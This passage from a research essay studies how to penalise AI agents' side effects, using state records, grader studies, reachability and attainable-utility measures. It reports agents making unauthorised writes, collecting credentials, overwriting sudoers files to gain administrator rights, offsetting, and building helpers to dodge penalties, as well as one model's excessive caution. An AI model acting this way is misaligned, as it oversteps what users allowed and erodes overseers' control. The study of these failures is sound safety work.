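| Sent a stray email and erased it from the sent folder | None, unless the record includes the recipient's mailbox | Sending and erasure |
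| Sent an authorised reply twice | Two new messages where the task expects one | None |
| Altered a record with its own script | One update | None, unless the program can interpret the script |

The fourth row follows from the SABENCH formula's use of a set, which holds each entry only once. Two replies to the same message reduce to one entry, which the user authorised, so the formula misses the second reply. The last row matters for agents that write and run code, as those in Agent-Diff do. Comparing states works however the agent made the change, whereas a log needs a fixed list of tools or some way to work out what each command did.

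Neither record is clearly better for the restored file. The state difference does not show that the file was missing for a time, when the colleague may have needed it. But a penalty that counted every write in the log would be one unit for deleting the file and two for deleting and restoring it, so an agent trained on it would learn to leave its mistakes in place. SABENCH avoids this because it reports only whether a run contained any unauthorised write. A penalty could combine the two records, for example by adding 1 for each stray change that remains at the end and 0.2 for each write that belongs to a change the agent reversed. The penalty would then be 1 for deleting the file and 0.4 for deleting and restoring it.

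### Unauthorised writes by eleven models

SABENCH builds its 201 tasks from 47 templates. Each template contains one of four traps: an ambiguous request, a second object that resembles the target, a change that can spread to other people, or a related record that might tempt the agent to do more than the user asked. The target may stand alone, belong to a series or thread, involve people outside the organisation, or have related records in another tool.

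Each model attempted every task once. An unauthorised write occurred in 12.8% of the runs counted as achieving the goal. However, 192 of these 252 runs were on the 45 ambiguous tasks, which have no goal conditions, so the program counts the goal as achieved whatever the agent does. On the other tasks, 60 of 1,477 successful runs contained an unauthorised write. This rate of 4.1% (95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%) is the better estimate of how often a check on success would pass a run that overstepped.

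The models differed much more in their unauthorised writes than in their success:

| Model | Runs that achieved the goal | Runs with an unauthorised write |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 would look equally good on a test that measured only success, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes in about three times as many runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low rate of unauthorised writes is partly due to excessive caution. On tasks with a clear request, it asked an unnecessary question and failed to do the work in 17.3% of runs, compared with 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

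Ambiguity was by far the most effective trap. The models wrote something before asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs, although their instructions told them to ask. The failure rate was 11.0% for tasks with a tempting related record, 7.8% for those with a look-alike and 6.5% for those where a change could spread. Failures were also about twice as common when the target belonged to a series or had related records in another tool as when it stood alone or involved outsiders.

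The formula treats all these writes alike, so how serious they were is less clear. People outside the workspace could see 170 of the 421 unauthorised writes. On tasks with a clear request, 103 of the 148 unauthorised writes affected an object that the user had not authorised the agent to change. Allowing any extra operation on an object the user did authorise lowers the overall rate only from 15.2% to 13.3%, while counting only writes that outsiders can see halves it to 7.6%. The rule is probably a little strict, because in all six cases where a majority of the outside judges disagreed with the benchmark, it had flagged a write that they considered authorised.

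A separate record of stray changes also shows what a precaution achieves. On 115 of the tasks, three of the models received an extra instruction to stop and ask before writing to anyone outside or to an object the user had not named. Their rates of unauthorised writes fell by 52% to 71%, while their success rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. A test of success alone would have missed the drop in unauthorised writes.

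### How often graders identify a side effect

The SABENCH program finds every unauthorised write if the agent can write only through the listed tools. A grader reviewing a run has to notice the write, which is harder in a long run. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as graders on 166 hours of desktop work that people had recorded as screenshots and lists of actions. Half of the recordings had more than about 120 steps.

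The recordings came in pairs with closely related instructions. When the researchers attached a recording to its partner's instruction, they got a run that looked competent and complete but did not match the request. In 232 of these mismatched runs, reviewers judged that the person had reached the requested goal but had also done something unrequested that created a cost, a risk or work for someone else. Claude Opus 4.7 passed one of these runs, which included a post to a channel that the whole organisation reads.

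GPT-5.5 did best, correctly identifying the side effect in only 24.1% of the 232 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 managed 12.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7.3%, while two small open models never identified it. The graders could choose which screenshots to open, and GPT-5.5 opened 12 per run on average. Its overall accuracy on the harder runs was lower when it received every screenshot at once.

The 24.1% figure understates how often GPT-5.5 noticed that something was wrong. A grader got credit only if it rejected the run and labelled the error as a side effect, rather than a critical mistake or a misunderstanding. GPT-5.5 rejected 90% of the 301 mismatched runs in the harder part of the benchmark. Of those 301 runs, 107 contain side effects, so even if all of the roughly 30 runs it got wrong were among them, it rejected at least 77. That would be enough for a reward that only passes or fails a run. A noticed-action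 penalty that deducts points for each violation needs the grader to identify the violation, which the graders did badly. GPT-5.5 also failed to accept 28% of the correct runs in the harder part, and false alarms at that rate would seriously weaken a penalty.

These results cannot be compared directly with SABENCH's because the tasks were different, people rather than agents performed them, and the errors came from swapped instructions. They do suggest that a side effect in a long run can have a low chance of being noticed, even when the agent does not try to hide it.

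A grader can also miss that the requested change never happened if the agent's text looks right. In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) set 40 tasks on real computers with working email, calendar, reminders and notes, and scored the final state. In one run, an agent wrote a good market briefing but saved the calendar entries in a file and the notes in a text document, so the calendar and the notes application remained empty.

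To estimate how much this matters, they had two models repeat the tasks in a version where the models only had to describe the updates in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 66.7 out of 100 in the text version and 59.8 when it had to make the changes. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 64.6 and 59.7. The comparison is imperfect because the models worked through the tasks again and the text version was easier. Most of the gap came from seven of the 80 pairs of runs. In those seven, the original run had failed to execute properly, and the text version scored 77 points higher on average. In another 13 pairs, describing a change instead of making it raised the score by 14 points on average.

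The snapshots in STAGE-Claw list notes by title and reminders by name, so they would not show an edit to the text of an existing note. *Coverage* is the share of an agent's real effects that the record captures, and a frame condition protects only what the record covers.

### Time, money and access

A list of changed records omits what the agent spent and what access it had. The agent uses up computing time, money and calls to paid services during the run, and the final state may not show this, so a program has to add them up as the agent works. The agent also holds permissions, *credentials* such as passwords and access keys, and *processes*, which are the programs it has started. A snapshot can list permissions and running processes if it covers the operating system as well as the application's data. A process left running at the end is a stray change that continues to use computing time.

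An agent can use a lot of resources without wasting them. In Liang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $6.55 per task and had the highest score, 77.1, while GPT-5.4 cost $0.69 and scored 65.4. The extra spending may well have produced the better result. But Qwen3.5-Plus made 59 tool calls per task and scored 59.7, while GPT-5.4 scored higher with only 22. A penalty on resource use should discourage wasted calls but not useful ones.

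Developers can charge for every unit or only for use above a budget. Let u_k be the amount of resource k that the agent used, q_k the price of a unit, and B_k the budget:

per-unit charge = Σ q_k · u_k

charge above a budget = Σ q_k · max(0, u_k − B_k)

In an invented example, an agent answers questions using paid searches. A correct answer earns 1 point, and each search subtracts 0.01 points. The budget in the last column allows 20 searches without a deduction.

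| Searches | Chance of a correct answer | Average reward with a charge per search | Average reward with a budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 92% | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 93% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

With a penalty per search, the agent does best to stop after three, but with the budget it does best to use all 20, because the last 17 help slightly and carry no penalty. Penalising every unit removes more waste, but the size of the penalty has to suit the task. At 0.05 per search, an agent would lose 1.5 points answering a difficult question that needed 30 searches, and it would learn not to try. A budget avoids this if it is high enough for each task. Many tests also have a hard limit, such as the 16 steps in SABENCH, which caps resource use but gives the agent no reason to use less.

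Permissions need a different measure, one that compares the access the agent used with the access the task required. In an example from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks about a calendar, and the agent can use either a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also open email and files. Both tools give the right answer and neither changes anything, so the state difference is empty either way. The paper counts a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a tool when it has not yet tried another that would do the job with less access.

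Researchers tested eleven models on 544 simulated scenarios, each with three low-access and three high-access tools. Each tool could complete the task, but the low-access ones sometimes failed temporarily, for example with a connection error. Six models used a high-access tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%.

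The models chose high-access tools much more often after low-access tools had failed. GPT-5.2 chose a high-access tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one low-access tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The study counts the switch after two failures as over-privileged only because a third low-access tool was still available. Changing approach at that point is arguably reasonable, though a real user might prefer the agent to try again or ask.

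Agents have shown the same tendency in other tests that made no attempt to trick them. *FORTIS* (2026) reports it across model families and subject areas. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), which covers training agents to take only the access a task needs, describes a test called AuthBench. In that test, ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, often took more access than they needed. They made more errors when requests were incomplete or emphasised convenience.

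A resource record should include the most access an agent held at any time, not just what it has at the end. An agent that gives itself wider rights, uses them and then gives them up leaves the same permissions table as one that never had them. Credentials are harder to track, because an agent can copy a password without changing anything. According to OpenAI, before the break-in at Hugging Face, one agent collected 14 users' credentials from a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Detecting this would require logging the credentials the agent obtained or used and comparing them with those it was given for the task.

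### The agent that made itself an administrator

The training run in which an agent gave itself administrator rights to set a post's "updated" time is a good test of what a record must contain. To get those rights, the agent overwrote /etc/sudoers.d, where Linux keeps rules on who may act as administrator. It then gained access to a running process and changed the time.

| Change | Did the task allow it? | Record that would contain it |
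|---|---|---|
| A new post | Yes | Snapshot of the site's data |
| The post's "updated" time | Yes | Snapshot of the site's data, if it keeps time fields |
| New administrator rules in /etc/sudoers.d | No | Snapshot of system files and permissions |
| Access to a running process | No | Log of commands and processes |

The change to /etc/sudoers.d would have shown that the agent had overreached. Nothing in the task called for it, so it would have remained after the program subtracted the allowed changes. A snapshot of the site's data alone would have contained only the post and its time, with no sign of a problem. If the agent had restored the original rules before finishing, comparing the first and last states would not have revealed the change, even with the system files included. Only a log of writes to those files would have recorded it.

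The case also shows why a single list of ignored fields cannot work for every task. Agent-Diff gives the time of the last update as an example of a field to ignore, but here that field was the postcondition.

OpenAI found the case by searching the models' written reasoning after the training run. A record of permissions would have flagged it in time to affect the reward, whatever the agent wrote. But the size of the penalty would still have mattered. The site offered no permitted way to set the time, so an agent that stayed within its bounds would presumably have earned nothing. If the finished post was worth 1 point and the penalty for the stray change was 0.3, an agent that took administrator rights would still have earned 0.7. Under Agent-Diff's rule it would have earned 0, the same as giving up, so training would have favoured neither. Giving up would have been the better choice only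 if the penalty was more than 1 point.

Someone would have to set that weight before the run. In a simple count, the new administrator rules are one stray change, just like the comment on the support ticket. They deserve a larger penalty because of what the agent could do with those rights afterwards, which neither a state difference nor a log of writes measures.

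## Measuring which outcomes stay within reach

Counting changes cannot distinguish trivial edits from a permanent loss. Removing a stray space from each of a thousand contact records adds a thousand entries to the state difference, while deleting the only copy of a contract adds just one. Weighting each kind of change separately helps, but only for the kinds that somebody thought of in advance.

The penalty could instead measure what the agent could still bring about afterwards. This would distinguish the contract, which nobody can restore, from the thousand spaces, which anyone could put back. *Reachability* is whether, or how quickly, the agent can get from the present state to a given one. Krakovna and colleagues build reachability into the penalty from their vase and omelette examples. That penalty is β times the *deviation measure* d(s; s′), their name for the distance between the actual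 state s and a baseline s′. The baseline and the deviation measure can each give the agent a reason to behave badly.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which is the one used when comparing snapshots from before and after a run. It works well in a test environment where only the agent acts, but badly when other people are changing things too. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and the sushi isn't in its way. But once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the penalty rises even though the agent didn't cause the change. The agent can prevent this by taking the dish off the belt. Stopping changes that others cause is called *interference*. In an office, the same penalty could teach an agent to lock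 a folder before a colleague clears out old drafts.

The *inaction* baseline avoids this. It is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalised for the meal. But this baseline fails in a second case, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after the rescue the actual world differs from the baseline at every step, and the agent keeps losing points. It scores highest by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. This is *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the benefit of its own task. An agent asked to cancel a mistaken payment might similarly cancel it, collect its reward and schedule the payment again.

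The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until its most recent step, then done nothing. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the penalty stops. The penalty applies to each change only once, when the agent makes it.

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines with a simple learning agent in grid worlds of a few squares. Each agent made 10,000 attempts, and the results are averages over 20 training runs. The table applies to the usual forms of both main deviation measures, which are explained below.

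| Baseline | Takes the sushi from the customer | Puts the vase back on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No |
| Inaction since the start | No | Yes |
| Inaction at the last step | No | No |

These are best-case results because, for each penalty, the experimenters chose the β that gave the best behaviour according to a score the agent never saw. A developer in a real setting would have no such score. Without any penalty, the agent already scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, where 1 is ideal. Adding a penalty with a badly chosen baseline lowered both scores to 0, so the penalty itself caused the bad behaviour.

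### Delayed effects and useful offsetting

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the breakage adds no penalty. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, which simulates what would follow if the agent stopped acting now, does the same from the baseline, and compares the two futures. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalised when it lets go.

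Even with rollouts, the penalty can be wrong when inaction is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent then receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), later described a deeper problem in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop. From then on, an open door is the default, so the agent has no reason to close it. In a more serious case, an agent speeds up on a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. The rollout shows a collision, so the agent is penalised when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once it is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default, and braking may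 even add to the penalty.

In both cases the agent should undo what it has done, but the stepwise baseline removes its reason to do so. Closing the door is offsetting, just as putting the vase back on the belt is. But taking the vase off the belt was the purpose of the task, while opening the door was only a means to reach the shop, and a baseline does not contain that information.

Vika therefore suggests returning to the baseline of inaction since the start and using the task reward to protect the result. The agent would receive a reward for every step at which the vase is safe, instead of a single reward for moving it. It would then lose more reward by putting the vase back than it would avoid in penalties. If developers cannot write the reward that way, they can restart the baseline each time the agent earns a reward. Naiff and Goel add that undoing a change soon afterwards is often helpful,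 but after a long time other people may have made decisions that depend on the change.

In the discussion under Vika's post, Alexander Turner argued against another candidate, which was to compare each new state with the one just before the action. Under that comparison, an agent that could keep running would receive a large penalty for letting someone switch it off.

### A room with a door and a vase

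The next choice is the deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the largest average of γ^N over all policies

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of slow routes. R is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. With γ = 1, speed does not matter, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

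The most direct measure is 1 − R(s; s′), which is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as return is impossible, so it is the same whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. In another test world, an agent had to push a box aside to reach its goal. It could push the box to the right, where it could move it again later, or take a shorter path that left the box stuck in a corner. Even pushing the box right left the agent on the other side of it, so the agent could not return to the exact starting position either way. The penalty was therefore the same for both paths, and the agent took the shorter one with every baseline.

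*Relative reachability* considers all states instead of only the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over every state x in S

S is the set of all possible states and |S| is their number. For each state x, the formula compares how reachable x is from the baseline with how reachable it is from the actual state. It counts any loss, treats gains as zero, and averages over all states. An agent with this penalty pushed the box to the right instead of into the corner, where the box would put more states out of reach.

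In an invented example, a room has a door that is open or closed and a vase that is whole or broken, which makes four possible states. The agent can open and close the door, but it cannot repair the vase. It starts with the door closed and the vase whole, and nothing changes unless it acts, so all three baselines are the same for its first action. Let γ = 1.

| What the agent does | States it can still reach | Relative reachability penalty, before multiplying by β |
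|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | 0 |
| Opens the door | All four | 0 |
| Breaks the vase | The two with a broken vase | 0.5 |
| Breaks the vase and hides the pieces | The two with a broken vase | 0.5 |

A snapshot comparison would count the open door and the broken vase as one change each. A penalty based on which outcomes stay within reach is zero for the door and half the maximum for the vase. Hiding the pieces could help the agent if it were penalised for what graders notice, but it doesn't change the reachability penalty, because the states with a whole vase are still out of reach.

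With γ = 0.99, one of the values used in the experiments, the penalty for opening the door is about 0.005, because some states are now one step further away. The penalty for breaking the vase is about 0.498. Discounting therefore adds a small penalty for changes the agent can reverse.

Krakovna and colleagues consider a similar room with two vases and no door, where breaking one vase again brings a penalty of 0.5. In another case, the agent breaks one vase but saves the other, which would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Two states are reachable either way, so a simple count of reachable states would show no loss. Under relative reachability, saving one vase does not fully make up for breaking the other. The penalty is 0.25, because the agent has lost one particular state that the baseline could still reach.

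The same formula works less well in a room with many vases, because it penalises each further breakage less than the last. Each broken vase halves the number of states that remain reachable, so breaking k of them brings a total penalty of 1 − 1/2^k. The first adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. An agent that has already deleted nine irreplaceable files would have almost no reason to spare the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from people's feedback, which could correct this. But choosing those weights would require some of the judgement that the formula was supposed to replace.

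### Penalties for gaining options

Relative reachability ignores gains, but gains can matter more than losses if an agent acquires passwords, money or control over other systems. *Attainable utility* is how well the agent could still do at some other goal from its present state. Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a penalty on changes in it in 2019 and called the method *attainable utility preservation*. The formula, as Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, gave it in 2020, is

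reward = r(s, a) − (β/n) · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|, summed over i = 1 to n

The agent is in state s and takes action a, for which the task reward is r(s, a). ∅ means doing nothing. The designer picks n *auxiliary goals*, which the agent never has to pursue. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The formula compares this total with what the agent could collect if it did nothing for one step instead, so the baseline is stepwise inaction. The bars denote the absolute value, so gains count as much as losses.

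An action that damages the world usually makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals may also preserve what people value, even if its designer does not know what that is.

Suppose each auxiliary goal in the four-state room is to reach one of the four states, with a reward of 1 for getting there and no discount. Breaking the vase changes two of the four values from 1 to 0, so the penalty is again 0.5. The penalty for opening the door is again 0.

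Now suppose somebody offers the agent a key. The agent can take it now and hand it back whenever it wants, but if it does nothing, the offer ends. The room then has eight states, because the agent may or may not hold the key in each of the original four. The agent can reach all eight if it takes the key, but only the four without the key if it waits. Taking the key makes no state less reachable, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0. It also raises four of the eight attainable values from 0 to 1, so attainable utility gives a penalty of 0.5, as much as for breaking the vase.

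This difference comes from how each formula treats gains, and a designer can change it. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures with a penalty on losses only and with a penalty on all changes. In one test world, a switch would end the run before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for all changes left it alone. The result didn't hold in another world, where switching the agent off froze it instead of ending the run. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalising every change can discourage improvements that people want.

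The case of the agent that gave itself administrator rights to change a post's "updated" time shows how narrow this protection can be. The agent's browser already ran with administrator rights, so if the agent had waited a step, it could still have taken wider access afterwards. The formula would therefore count only the delay. With a discount of 0.99, being five steps from an auxiliary goal instead of six is worth about 0.01. Attainable utility measures the best the agent could do, so access within easy reach counts almost the same as access it already has. In practice, developers estimate these values from the agent's experience. If the estimate did not include the route to wider access, taking that route would register as a large gain.

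The *future tasks* method is a close relative of relative reachability. It rewards the agent for remaining able to do whatever task it might receive next, where each possible task is to reach some state. In Naiff and Goel's version of the formula, a state that takes the agent N steps to reach, and would take N′ steps from the baseline, adds

γ^max(N, N′)

to the agent's credit. The slower of the two routes sets the amount. The agent gains nothing by becoming faster than the baseline, and it loses nothing over states that the baseline could never have reached. In the sushi restaurant, it therefore has no reason to save the dish for a later task. Naiff and Goel describe the method as equivalent to relative reachability when actions have certain outcomes.

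### Attainable utility in SafeLife

The 2018 test worlds were small enough for a program to compute reachability between every pair of states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli instead used SafeLife, a game with billions of states. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. An agent moves through the grid and earns points for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns get in its way but do not affect the task reward. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from those that would have been there without the agent.

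The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which was not chosen for its meaning. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number as high as possible. A second network learned over a million steps how well the agent could do at this goal from each state. The agent then trained on its task with the penalty. The table compares the results with those of the same training method without a penalty.

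| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

Turner and colleagues also trained an agent whose penalty was roughly the number of cells that differed from the start. It caused fewer side effects than the attainable-utility agent when removing patterns and when there were more green cells. But it earned less task reward on every task, partly because it was penalised for moving a crate even if it could move the crate back. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned nothing.

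This is the most direct comparison between counting changes and measuring options, but it doesn't settle which works better. The counting penalty compared each state with the starting state, while the attainable-utility penalty compared it with one step of inaction. The starting-state baseline may explain why counting failed among randomly appearing cells, because those cells raised the count whatever the agent did. In the still worlds, where the baseline mattered less, counting was often safer but less productive than measuring options.

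Some of the benefit may also depend on the agent's familiarity with the levels. The main tests used the same eight levels for training and testing. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, the penalty cut the side-effect score from 4.25 to 2.19 on eight fixed levels and kept 98% of the reward. When every attempt used a new level, the best setting that kept the full reward lowered the score only from 5.04 to 3.95.

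In SafeLife, adding auxiliary goals lowered the agent's reward, which the theory does not explain. More goals should protect more of what people might value, and they had done so in earlier, smaller worlds. But the agent earned a reward of 30.9 with one auxiliary goal, 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who suggest studying the learned estimates more closely.

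They left SafeLife's navigation tasks to future work. In these tasks, the agent has to cross either fragile green patterns or yellow ones that soon recover from any disturbance. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports tests of a simpler side-effect penalty on these tasks. Heavier penalties reduced the damage, but it remained substantial, and the agents did not reliably choose the yellow route at any penalty weight. The right choice depends on which patterns recover, and a measure of reachability should in principle capture that. The result shows that the problem is hard for a simple penalty, but not whether attainable utility would solve it.

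### Uses with language-model agents

These experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and their agents were small networks or tables of values trained from scratch on a single game. Researchers working with language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 have mostly borrowed parts of the idea. Calculating the full measures for an office system would require modelling everything the agent could do next, which takes far too much computation.

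The easiest substitute is to label each tool. *Small agents should know what their tools do* gives every tool one of four labels, according to whether it only computes, reads data, changes data in a way that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible. The last category covers deleting data, paying money and reaching other people. Sending an email counts as irreversible, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipient can't unread it. The agent must propose an irreversible action and wait for the user to confirm it.

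Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B deleted or sent things 94 times without confirmation on one set of test tasks. Training on correct examples raised its task success from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools were new to it. But the habit of asking first carried over only partly to the new tools. The model had learned, without seeing the labels, to ask before using particular tools. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

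*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses reachability in a different sense. It bounds the probability that an agent will trigger an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, before the task ends. It estimates the bound from logs and treats the language model as a replaceable part, so developers don't have to repeat the analysis for each new model. The paper reports tests of one filter, built from a scripted agent's logs, on that agent and on three open-weight language models. The filter stops dangerous actions at run time and does not change what training rewards.

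Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes an extension of attainable utility preservation in a mathematical design for an agent that accepts being switched off. The design has five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. Because the task comes last, no amount of task reward can justify a larger impact, whereas under an ordinary penalty a large enough reward can, with β determining how large it must be.

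The closest use of the actual formula is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep its shape but replace the attainable values with scores from a group of overseers:

penalty for action a = Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|, summed over the overseers

Here q_i(a) is overseer i's score for action a, and a₀ is a cautious default. The agent takes the action whose usefulness minus weighted penalty is highest. The weight rises after a violation and falls after a safe step, so the violation rate settles near a target the developer sets.

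They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for deception, theft, betrayal and other misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each action was. Five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each covering one concern, such as honesty or fairness. The default was the available action with the fewest violations, and only violations beyond that minimum counted. The table gives averages from ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

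| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target nearly halved the violations without lowering the reward, while the strictest lowered the reward by about a quarter. Rewards varied a good deal between runs, so small differences mean little. In a second experiment, with a coding agent that was sometimes instructed to insert security flaws, the results also stayed close to the targets.

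Despite its formula, this method is a noticed-action penalty. The overseers judge only what they can read, and if they all give a harmful action the same score as the default, its penalty is zero. Overman and Bayati's guarantee assumes that this never happens. The original formula doesn't depend on overseers noticing the harm, because breaking a vase changes the attainable values even if every overseer misses it. Replacing those values with overseers' opinions makes the method practical for language models, but the penalty then misses unnoticed changes that a footprint penalty would count.

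### A helper outside the measurement

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent itself could do. Armstrong (2020) argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent can therefore keep its own measured options unchanged while a helper it built does the work.

In Armstrong's grid world, a robot gets its reward when any robot presses a blue button. The single auxiliary goal is for any robot to reach a red button. The first robot is penalised when it becomes better able to achieve that goal than if it had done nothing. It starts eight moves from the red button, where, with an illustrative discount of 0.9, the goal is worth 0.9^8, or about 0.43. One move from the button, the goal is worth 0.9, so the penalty for standing there is 0.47. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so a heavy enough penalty makes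 the robot go the long way round.

The robot can also assemble a second robot from nearby parts and send it along the short route. The first robot is still eight moves from the red button, so its own attainable value stays at 0.43 and the penalty is zero, even when the second robot is right next to the button.

The helper gets around the penalty only if the first robot gives up control of it. If the first robot could order the helper onto the red button, the first robot's attainable value would rise and the penalty would apply. The helper also must not be on course to press the red button on its own, because the first robot could then achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting. The penalty was supposed to stop the robot from becoming able to reach the red button. With a helper, the penalty only stops anyone from pressing the button, which is a much weaker restriction.

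The stepwise baseline does worse. Its penalty is zero whenever the agent does nothing, because the action and the comparison are then the same. In Armstrong's example, the robot programs its helper to wait two turns and then do whatever the robot would like. During those two turns the robot could still go straight to the red button, so building the helper does not change the robot's attainable value. After that, the robot does nothing forever and incurs no penalty, while the helper acts without restriction. Inaction rollouts partly fix this, because the simulated futures include what the helper does while the robot is idle. The helper then faces roughly the same limits as under the inaction baseline.

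Armstrong regards the helper as an example of a more general weakness. The penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. A robot that made itself unable to turn while walking could take the short route past the red button without a helper, because it could not turn towards the button.

One reply is that the trick avoids penalties on gains but not on losses. Armstrong shows this with a helper that needs the first robot's legs. Once the robot gives up its legs, it can no longer reach the red button, so a penalty on losses applies unless the robot can still order the helper to go there. Relative reachability therefore still mostly works. Attainable utility is weakened more, because its main advantage was discouraging agents from gathering power.

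Even so, these penalties protect only against losses of the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about both future tasks and attainable utility. Suppose an agent copies a team's files to a place that only it can open and then deletes the originals. It can restore every file, so relative reachability without discounting gives a penalty of zero, even though the team has lost its work. Naiff and Goel point out more generally that a powerful enough agent can do drastic things and still keep its own ability to reach other states. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner also acknowledged that a vase breaking on the other side of the planet may never affect what the agent could achieve, so it would not show up in the penalty.

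Another proposed repair uses the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. An agent gathers power mostly to do its task better, so penalising it for becoming more able to do the task should directly discourage gathering power. A helper that held the agent back would also hold back its task. But this version still compares each action with a step of inaction, so the penalty vanishes once the agent has built a helper and stopped acting. It also no longer protects vases that have nothing to do with the task.

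A commenter on Armstrong's post considered dropping the comparison with inaction and penalising the agent whenever the auxiliary goal becomes easy to achieve. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at that goal, because the formula does not distinguish between people and helpers. The commenter concluded that reliable measures in complex settings will need specific knowledge of those settings. Another participant disagreed, arguing that simple measures had already worked in complex environments.

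The most practical reply is to measure the world as well as the agent's options. Naiff and Goel describe an early proposal to track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of a stock exchange, and to penalise departures from what they would have been without the agent. Such a measure counts a change whether the agent or its helper caused it. A state difference does too, as long as the last snapshot comes after the helper has acted.

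Armstrong worked out the helper's programs by hand, and none of the agents in the gridworld or SafeLife experiments built a helper. Language-model agents, however, routinely write scripts and schedule jobs. Training would reinforce handing the risky step to a script if that lowered the measured penalty. But the script, the scheduled job and the running process are themselves changes, and a snapshot that covers the operating system would include them before the helper had done anything.

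## Whether complete recording stops rewarding concealment

If a snapshot includes a scheduled job, the job counts against the agent even if nobody reads the snapshot. This is the main reason to expect complete recording to remove the advantage of going unnoticed. If an agent makes the same changes in two runs but tries to hide them from graders in only one, hiding them should not reduce the penalty.

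1. The record contains the same changes for both runs, so both lose the same number of points.
2. Hiding takes effort, so the run with hidden changes earns no more for the task than the open one, and usually a little less.
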